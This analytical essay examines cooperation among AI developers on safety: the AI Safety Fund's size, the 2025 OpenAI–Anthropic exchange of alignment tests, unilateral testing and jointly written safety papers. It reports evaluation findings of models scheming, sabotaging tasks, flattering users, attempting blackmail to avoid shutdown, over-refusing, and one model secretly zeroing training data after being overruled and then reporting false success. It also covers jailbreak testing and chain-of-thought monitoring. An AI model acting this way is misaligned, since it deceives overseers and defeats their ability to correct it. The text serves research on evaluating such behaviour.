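A chart in the trade magazine R&D World, published alongside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Press accounts of the company's S-1, the filing for its planned stock-market listing, are consistent with this figure but don't confirm it, because they report different items. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the same six months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $10.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.5 billion in the third.

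By R&D World's figure, both rounds of grants together equal about 0.1 percent of what one member, Anthropic, spent on research in six months, or roughly four hours of that spending.

The choice of year matters, however, because Anthropic was far smaller in 2023, when the donors set up the fund. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the analyst Josh You, puts the company's spending on computing power at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, discusses a leaked financial statement that lists OpenAI's total costs for that year as $34 billion.

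| Spending by one company | Amount | Both grant rounds ($9.2 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computing power, 2023 | $433 million | 2.1% |
| Anthropic, computing power for research, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.74 billion | 0.09% |
| Anthropic, operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.03% |

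The share is so small today mainly because the fund hasn't grown along with the developers. Anthropic's yearly spending on computing power has risen roughly ninetyfold since 2023, and a fund that had kept pace would now hold more than $1 billion. Nobody promised that it would, and grants mostly pay for people's time, so there is no particular reason for them to rise as fast as spending on computing power. But the FMF has reported no further contributions to the fund.

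The ratio also doesn't show how much the developers spend on safety themselves. They do most of this work in-house and rarely disclose what it costs. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending separates computing power from staff and other costs but has no category for safety. Some useful safety work is also cheap. Writing 322 good virology questions, for example, takes experts' time but hardly any computing power.

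A better test would compare joint safety research with private safety research. In the model of two firms that run both kinds in parallel, joint work makes up 20 to 80 percent of the total. Suppose one founder paid for a quarter of the two rounds, or $2.3 million, which is a high estimate given the philanthropic money. For this to be at least 20 percent of its safety research, the company could have spent no more than $9.2 million on safety research of its own over the whole period. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything other than computing power. Anthropic has several safety research teams and very likely spent much more than $9.2 million of this on them. Even without exact figures for in-house work, the fund therefore falls well short of the model's range.

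Free-riding could explain some of the shortfall, since anyone may use the fund's results and nothing suggests that the companies set their safety budgets together. But it can't explain all of it. In the earlier model of industry-wide accidents, four identical firms that decide separately each do a quarter of the safety work they would do under a joint budget. If the founders gave $3 million each while free-riding, a joint budget would have been $12 million each, or $48 million in total. That total is still only half a percent of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026. The founders probably put a low value on this kind of outside research in 2023, or expected to do the important work better themselves.

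More direct evidence would be that a company gave less because the others gave more. Outsiders cannot check for this while individual contributions stay secret.

The fund's design does little to discourage free-riding either. Katz's finding that cost sharing increases research depends on partners sharing the cost of each *additional* piece of work. A one-off gift to a common fund has no such effect, because the donor pays the whole of any extra dollar it gives, while its rivals benefit as much as it does. The founders could have agreed to match each other's gifts, so that an extra dollar from one drew a dollar from each of the other three and bought four dollars of research. That would have given each founder a much stronger reason to give more, but the FMF has described no such rule.

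A defender of the fund could reply that it doesn't need to be large, because developers, philanthropies and governments already pay for safety research in other ways. A small fund can do a lot of good by paying for work that these funders don't cover, such as a test that no single developer controls. The virology test is a real achievement for the money.

This is a fair defence of the grants the fund made, but a less convincing explanation of why the fund stayed small, because it had many applicants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second round drew over 100 proposals, and about one in ten got money. Funding 100 proposals at the average grant of about $470,000 would have cost about $47 million. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but safety groups can evidently use larger sums. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave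 is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million philanthropic grant, three times the size of the whole AISF.

### What the companies keep to themselves

The fund better fits the rivalry prediction, that competitors cooperate on work far from the products they compete to sell. At least six of the 11 projects in the second round appear from their titles to deal with biological or cyber misuse. For example, Faculty AI is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses in AI models, and the University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. A developer gains no obvious advantage in selling its model by learning from such work how dangerous the model is.

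The companies also pool only their money. Outsiders do the research, so engineers from rival developers don't have to work together or explain their methods to each other. The rule about deployed models means hardly anything about how a company trains its models can leak to a competitor, because a researcher who studies a model already on the market can see roughly what a customer sees. The fund is therefore quite different from the research joint ventures in the economic models, where firms share their own results.

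None of the second-round titles mentions training methods or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). The founders had listed interpretability in 2023 among the fields in which they would coordinate research, but they had also said that they would concentrate on tests and benchmarks first. Outside researchers are a natural choice for that work, since a developer has an obvious conflict of interest when it evaluates its own model. The absence of training methods therefore fits the rivalry prediction but does not prove that rivalry caused it.

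Some of the grants are closer to the companies' products. Apollo Research received one to build monitors for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers or users wouldn't accept. These monitors examine an agent's outward behaviour and need no access to its internal workings. Developers sell agents, and customers would presumably pay more for one they could trust, so this work has some commercial value. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how agents in a group punish each other's misconduct.

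These last projects are also weak evidence against the signalling explanation, because a company that wanted only to impress politicians would have little reason to fund a study of sanctions among chatbots. The biological tests fit the signalling and rivalry explanations equally well.

Other facts fit the signalling explanation better. The fund launched just before an international summit, as that explanation would predict. At least four of the six people on the FMF's board work in policy or public affairs. The developers also spend comparable sums on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and nearly $2 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its total for those six months exceeded the FMF's entire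 operating revenue for fiscal 2025.

But if the fund were mainly a way to win influence, 2026 would have been a good year to add to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both set lobbying records in the first quarter, so they clearly cared what Washington thought. A new round of safety grants would have cost little, but none came. The FMF hasn't advertised the fund heavily either, with four news items on its page between April 2024 and December 2025. Perhaps the founders wanted the publicity in 2023 and later lost interest, or found that lobbying worked better. A company may also prefer to give where it doesn't have to share the credit. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million, four times the size of the AISF, for 163 community non-profits, though not for safety research.

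Meridian, an outside organisation, used to run the fund and stood between the developers and the people testing their models. Now the FMF manages the grants, and the developers sit on its board. That needn't bias the choice of projects, but it makes the fund less useful as a signal, since a sceptical regulator has more reason to doubt the results.

### Later members

Amazon and Meta joined the FMF after the founders had set up the fund. Both now have seats on the board, but neither appears in the FMF's list of the fund's supporters. Their safety teams can still use the virology test. This fits the membership prediction, because a company has little reason to pay for research it will get anyway.

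Timing may also explain why the two companies have not contributed to the fund. The FMF has announced no later appeal for money, so perhaps nobody asked them. They may well be paying towards the FMF's general budget, which rose by half between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The FMF has reported no new money for the fund over the same period. The general budget supports some benefits for members only, such as a seat on the board and a place in the information exchange. If the newcomers' payments caused the increase, companies were willing to pay for benefits they could keep within the group and left the open research to the original donors. The FMF publishes only the budget's total, so this is a guess.

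## The 2025 exchange of alignment tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies behind the AI Safety Fund contributed only money and left the research to outsiders. In the summer of 2025, two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their in-house alignment evaluations on each other's models. These evaluations test whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

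Both companies had more at stake in this exchange than in the fund, because each could learn where the other's models failed and tell the other's customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the results as useful to businesses choosing between models.

### How the tests worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. All six were already on the market. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current models. o3 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could work with or without this step, and OpenAI mostly left it on.

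The companies gave each other access to their models through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models behaved with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers would have encountered.

OpenAI mostly used fixed sets of questions and scenarios to test four areas: obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety training, stating facts accurately, and scheming (lying, deliberately underperforming or cheating on a task). A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes a more exploratory approach. Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and researchers hand-built fictional situations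 in which a model could choose to do harm. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long.

### What OpenAI found

Claude did best at following the *instruction hierarchy*, the rule that a developer's standing instructions outrank what a user types. In one test, where the developer gives the model a password to keep secret and the user tries to extract it, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. When users tried over several turns to persuade a model to ignore its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and beat the other OpenAI models by a wider margin.

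Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did less well against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. But after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's two reasoning models to mistakes by the automatic grader.

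The models differed most in how they handled questions they might get wrong. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in the hallucination tests, which check whether a model invents facts. As a result, they made few false statements but weren't much use. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and differed mainly in how often they attempted an answer. With web access, these questions were almost trivial even for the models of 2025.

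To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model through 13 simulated work situations, 100 times each. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would produce a much better result. The test checks whether the model breaks its promise and whether it lies about doing so. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did about as badly. Across all the situations, the two companies' models showed almost no difference.

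### What Anthropic found

In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

Every model was sometimes *sycophantic*: it flattered users or agreed with them when it shouldn't have. In the worst cases, a model objected at first and then began to agree with a simulated user's delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Every model would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

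The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's models at secretly sabotaging a task. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, this was mainly because they were generally more capable agents. After an adjustment for general ability, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

In these tests, o3 wrongly refused in about 4 percent of extreme scenarios, compared with under 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's factual tests, Sonnet 4 had been the one that refused too much. A model can be over-cautious about facts and relaxed about odd requests, or the reverse, and a company that used only its own tests could easily notice just one of these tendencies.

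Anthropic's researchers were not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models. They were somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

### Why the scores don't make a league table

Both companies warned readers against ranking the models. OpenAI pointed out that each side knew its own models better and had different access to the other's, and that the scenarios were deliberately extreme. It said that "it is therefore not appropriate to draw sweeping claims from these results." Anthropic's researchers gave similar warnings about their artificial scenarios.

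Several of the known biases in these tests favour Claude. OpenAI's testers found many of their prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and built the scheming situations against o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, so these tests are likely to be harder on OpenAI's models than on anyone else's. Anthropic used a text-based set-up that didn't follow OpenAI's API recommendations and may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. It also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have skewed them in either direction.

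Results that go against these biases are therefore more believable. Anthropic rated o3 above its own Opus 4 even though Anthropic's test setup may have put o3 at a disadvantage. Claude's small lead in resisting users who argue with its instructions is weaker evidence, since the prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's models.

### The exchange as a repeated game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the whole AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The comparison fits an exchange of tests rather well, because only two developers take part and they can repeat the exchange.

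Suppose that cooperating means giving the rival proper access, testing its models fairly and using the results only for safety. Cheating could mean training one's own model on the rival's answers, or publicising the rival's failures while obstructing tests of one's own models. The payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | R | S |
| **Company cheats** | T | P |

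In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If the companies play once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that each company cooperates until the other cheats, and after that never cooperates again. A company that always cooperates gets

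R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A company that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is worthwhile if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a company gains by cheating today. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount it then loses in each later round. S doesn't appear because a cheat never receives it, but the risk of receiving it may deter a company from cooperating at all. Even when δ is high enough, two companies that expect each other to cheat will both cheat.

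If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A company that values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, but thinks there is only an even chance of another exchange, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it cheats. If a different design lowers T to 3.5, the threshold drops to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and the same company cooperates.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the victim notices only after a second round, the cheater collects T twice, and δ² rather than δ must reach the old threshold. In the first example, δ must then be at least 0.71. AI companies may be slow to detect cheating because copying a model through its API can look much like ordinary use.

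Three features of the 2025 design kept T low. The models were already on sale, so a company that wanted to copy a rival's answers could do so as a customer and gained little more from the exchange. The companies published simultaneously, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) notes, so neither could wait for public reaction to the other's report before deciding whether to release its own. Each company also worked through an API, which let it see what the other's models did but not how they had been trained.

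These precautions may have pushed T below R. If so, the exchange was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating would have been worthwhile even if the companies never expected another exchange. That seems a better explanation of their cooperation than the threat of future punishment, since they called the exercise a pilot and couldn't count on a second round. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that rival developers can keep cooperating when cheating is tempting.

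### What each side learned

Each company could buy access to the other's models without permission, but it needed the other's cooperation to learn how its own models performed on the other's private tests. Those tests were written by people who didn't share its assumptions. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes finding the blind spots left by such assumptions as one of the aims.

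Much of what Anthropic found confirmed what OpenAI already knew. The findings on misuse and sycophancy largely matched problems OpenAI was already working on, and the good results for o3 agreed with OpenAI's own. The new material covered unusual areas that OpenAI hadn't emphasised, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality.

OpenAI also found a flaw in its automatic grader by using it on unfamiliar models. The grader tended to mark a response as a failure when a model steered a harmful request towards something harmless instead of refusing outright. It made this kind of mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. A developer that tests only its own models could take years to notice that its grader is biased towards one style of refusal.

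Anthropic got a detailed account of how often Claude refused factual questions, and evidence that letting Opus 4 reason for longer didn't reliably make it behave better. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as saying that the findings had helped it learn about its models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools.

The exchange did not require either company to share a method for making a better product, which fits the rivalry prediction. The hallucination results come closest to an exception, since customers care about accuracy. Anthropic learned from them that Claude refused too often, but not how OpenAI had got o3 to answer.

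The signalling explanation also has some support. OpenAI said it wanted to demonstrate how labs can collaborate, and it could get credit for openness by publishing unflattering results that hurt it less because they concerned older models. It had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and its report repeatedly mentions that GPT-5 had improved on the weaknesses in question. Still, the reports contain far more technical detail than a public-relations exercise would need, including descriptions of failures by the testers' own grader.

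### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

The companies ran their tests in June and July. On 1 August, before publishing the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before its launch. Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that the access was for benchmarking and safety improvements, which were standard in the industry.

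Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, but it did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access. Anthropic had already withdrawn most Claude access from the coding tool Windsurf in June, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

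Under the model's strategy, in which one offence ends cooperation for good, both companies would have abandoned the exchange. Instead, they published together 26 days later. Anthropic punished what it saw as a commercial offence by commercial means and left the safety project alone, and OpenAI didn't retaliate. Their restraint is more encouraging than the exchange itself, because the companies had a real quarrel. But the tests were already finished, so going ahead required little more of either company, and pulling out would have wasted their work.

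The dispute also shows how hard it can be to separate safety testing from market research. An engineer who gives a rival's model difficult programming tasks may be checking whether it cheats, or finding out how good their own company's next product has to be. The two can look identical from outside, and Anthropic can keep its promise to allow one while forbidding the other only if it can tell them apart.

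### A second round that came close

No second exchange appears to have taken place. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to agreeing to one. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

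*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats an account that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". The article is an investment column that relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so it is better evidence that the deal failed than of why it failed.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. One is *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The other is liability. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar scheme, argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary.

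Neither obstacle fits the reported terms very well. A rival with access only to commercial models could learn little more than a customer could, and the promise not to keep data would have made distillation a breach of contract. Liability is a more serious worry, because a company that keeps selling a model after a formal warning leaves a written record. But a rival can create much the same record by testing the model on its own and publishing the result.

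A binding contract should have made cheating less attractive, since the victim could sue. The deal failed anyway, which suggests that the companies saw too little benefit in cooperating. In the example with T at 3.5, if legal costs and the risk of lawsuits lower R from 3 to 2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the payoff from cheating, T, stays the same. The companies haven't explained their motives, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the history better than a sudden fear of theft.

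Cross-testing still has prominent supporters, including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That work doesn't necessarily involve testing each other's models.

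### Testing rivals without an agreement

A developer can also test its competitors' public models without asking, as Anthropic was already doing in 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put models from several companies into simulated jobs where harmful behaviour such as blackmail would help them, and released its methods for others to use. Anthropic and researchers at the Thinking Machines Lab also tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 scenarios that set one principle against another.

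The most recent example is much broader than the exchange. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, in which an AI auditor simulates the people and computer systems around the model under test.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans training that would remove some of a model's internal representations of itself. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for this change with zeros, so the training did nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

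Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 combined runs, but they often interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

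These figures can't be used to rank the models either, as Lynch and colleagues say. They developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in a version that nobody has tried. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the study's method for error bars, 11 covert cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 34 and 74 percent, and a model with none in 20 could still have a rate of up to 16 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its runs, more than any other model, that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

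Even so, one-sided testing has advantages. It covered three times as many developers as the exchange did, without anyone negotiating a contract. Anthropic's researchers could publish an embarrassing result about Gemini without Google's consent. Lynch and colleagues also used a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, as the judge, which removes one of the doubts about the 2025 exchange, in which Anthropic used Claude models for much of the scoring.

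A company that tests its rivals' models without their participation may treat them unfairly, because it can focus on their weaknesses and they have no chance to object to the set-up. In an exchange, each company knows the other will grade its models too, which should encourage some restraint. Lynch and colleagues partly offset the risk of unfairness by reporting failures in Claude and publishing the transcripts, so that Google's staff can check the judge's verdicts.

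Public access can also be withdrawn. The 2025 dispute showed that a developer can shut out a competitor, and governments can intervene too. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic cut access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals. Ordinary customers' access also has technical limits. Some of Anthropic's 2025 tests require writing the start of the model's answer to see how it continues, which OpenAI's API didn't let outsiders do.

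For models already on sale, reciprocal testing adds relaxed safeguards, more dependable access and some pressure to be fair. These benefits are useful but may not justify months of legal work at both companies.

Outsiders can't buy access to unreleased models as they can to released ones, but a warning before launch can still prevent harm. Developers can't rely entirely on their own checks to provide that warning. After cybersecurity incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Yet both the 2025 exchange and the 2026 draft left out unreleased models. A competitor that tested one would learn what was coming and how good it was, so the temptation to cheat is greatest with these models.

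A tester with no competing product has less use for such secrets. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a Claude model before its release. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, but notes doubts about how independent these evaluators are and how far the science of testing has come.

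## Safety papers written jointly by researchers at rival developers

OpenAI and Anthropic had abandoned their second exchange of tests by September 2026. In December, a paper on how training shapes the behaviour of AI models had seven authors, including one researcher from each company. Researchers can write such a paper without a contract between their employers or access to each other's models, so this kind of cooperation can continue when more formal plans fail. Outsiders can also see it easily, since authors usually list their employers.

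### What a joint paper can measure

Economists who study how knowledge passes between firms mostly look at citations, joint papers and job moves.

Citations, usually in patents, show which earlier work an inventor or a patent examiner thought relevant. They miss whatever a firm keeps secret, such as its use of a rival's published method in a product. They can also overstate the flow of knowledge, because an examiner may add a reference to work the inventor had never seen.

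A joint paper shows that people from two firms worked on the same problem and presumably talked about it, but it doesn't show how much either employer learned. One author may have spent a year on experiments and another an afternoon commenting on a draft. Conversations that never lead to a paper don't appear in the publication record.

People who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. Economists can track the moves but can't observe what people tell their new colleagues. AI developers probably learn a lot from each other this way, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

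A 2023 OpenAI paper on checking a model's reasoning step by step had ten authors. By July 2025, Bowen Baker was still at OpenAI, Jan Leike was at Anthropic, John Schulman had moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded Safe Superintelligence. A count of joint papers would leave this one out as the work of a single company, although four companies now employed people who had worked on it.

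### Counts of company safety papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three authors, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched the companies' websites and a preprint server and put each paper in one category. They found 80:

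| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five smaller categories | 11 |

They found none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and none on controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

The large number of papers on human feedback fits poorly with the rivalry prediction that companies mainly share research far from their products. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it less likely to offend or to help with crimes, but it also makes the model much more helpful, which Delaney and colleagues consider the largest benefit to companies. Perhaps the companies gave away less than it appears, because the basic technique had been public since 2017 and they may have kept their best refinements to themselves. But they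 didn't restrict their publications to work without commercial value.

The count can't show how often rivals write together, because Delaney and colleagues searched the preprint server by the first author's employer. A paper led by an OpenAI researcher with a co-author at Anthropic would count as OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, also organises its evidence by company. It starts from a tracker called AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, and adds research up to June 2026. The four papers below are therefore examples of joint work and can't show how common it is.

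### A position paper with 41 authors

The best-known joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), is about monitoring a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before it answers. The paper argues that developers should use automated monitors to check this text for signs of planned misbehaviour, and should avoid changes that make it unreadable.

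Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and within a single step information travels only upward. Information can return to the bottom layer only through the words the model writes, which it reads at the next step. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the text at some point. People can usually read this text because models learn to write from human language. Models that cheat on a task have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

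A model that earns rewards only for correct answers may drift away from ordinary English in its reasoning. If developers also reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. New designs could let a model reason in strings of numbers instead of text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when choosing a design or deciding whether to release a model.

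*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) has 41 authors, of whom 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. But the two lead authors worked outside the developers, Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The three senior authors, whom the paper describes as advisers, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one from each.

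The joint paper added a position the companies could all support, but they probably learned little from each other through it, because each had already published its own research on the subject. Five of the six OpenAI authors had written OpenAI's March 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models. Four of the five Anthropic authors had worked on a May paper about whether models' written reasoning matches what they do, and three of the Google DeepMind authors had worked on another about when models need to reason in writing.

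Developers have followed its advice in part. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the safety reports it issues with new models now include tests of monitorability. It also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training, and said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none published all four of the measures it recommends. A complete lack of tools doesn't explain this, since *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed cheap measures of whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps that matter.

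Keeping models' reasoning readable may also become expensive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing their reasoning down, though it finds that developers may be able to train models to stay readable. If a design that reasons without words were much better, a developer that rejected it would bear the commercial cost alone, while every developer would benefit from the lower risk of an accident. This is the free-riding problem again, and a position paper doesn't solve it because it binds nobody.

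### Theory with rivals, experiments with one developer

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) is mainly theoretical. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, and some of the model's traits become more common as a side effect. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors propose a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures cause this, and test it on several models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

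Four of the authors work at Apollo, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Apollo was again the link between the rivals. According to a note on the paper, the research agenda and the broader judgements came from the Apollo authors alone, so the developers' employees joined a project that Apollo had defined.

Five months earlier, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) had studied a similar question by experiment. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Six of the eight authors came from Apollo, two from OpenAI and none from a rival developer.

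The difference between these two papers fits the rivalry prediction well. The experiment needed unfinished versions of a commercial model, from which a competitor could learn how OpenAI's training works, whereas researchers could develop the theory without sharing anyone's models. Alexander Meinke of Apollo worked on both papers. He could apply general lessons from one to the other even if he kept OpenAI's details confidential, and a list of the companies on each paper would miss that spillover.

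General theory isn't always far from products, however. The team behind a model called Beam used a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics, to predict how their own model would change in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes the (logarithmic) weight of a behaviour by

κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If two behaviours score equally well, one that appears in 10 percent of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one that appears in 1 percent. A developer could use this to catch a bad habit early, or to strengthen a skill that customers will pay for. The Beam report came out in November, before the joint paper, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the joint paper leaked anything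 to Beam's team.

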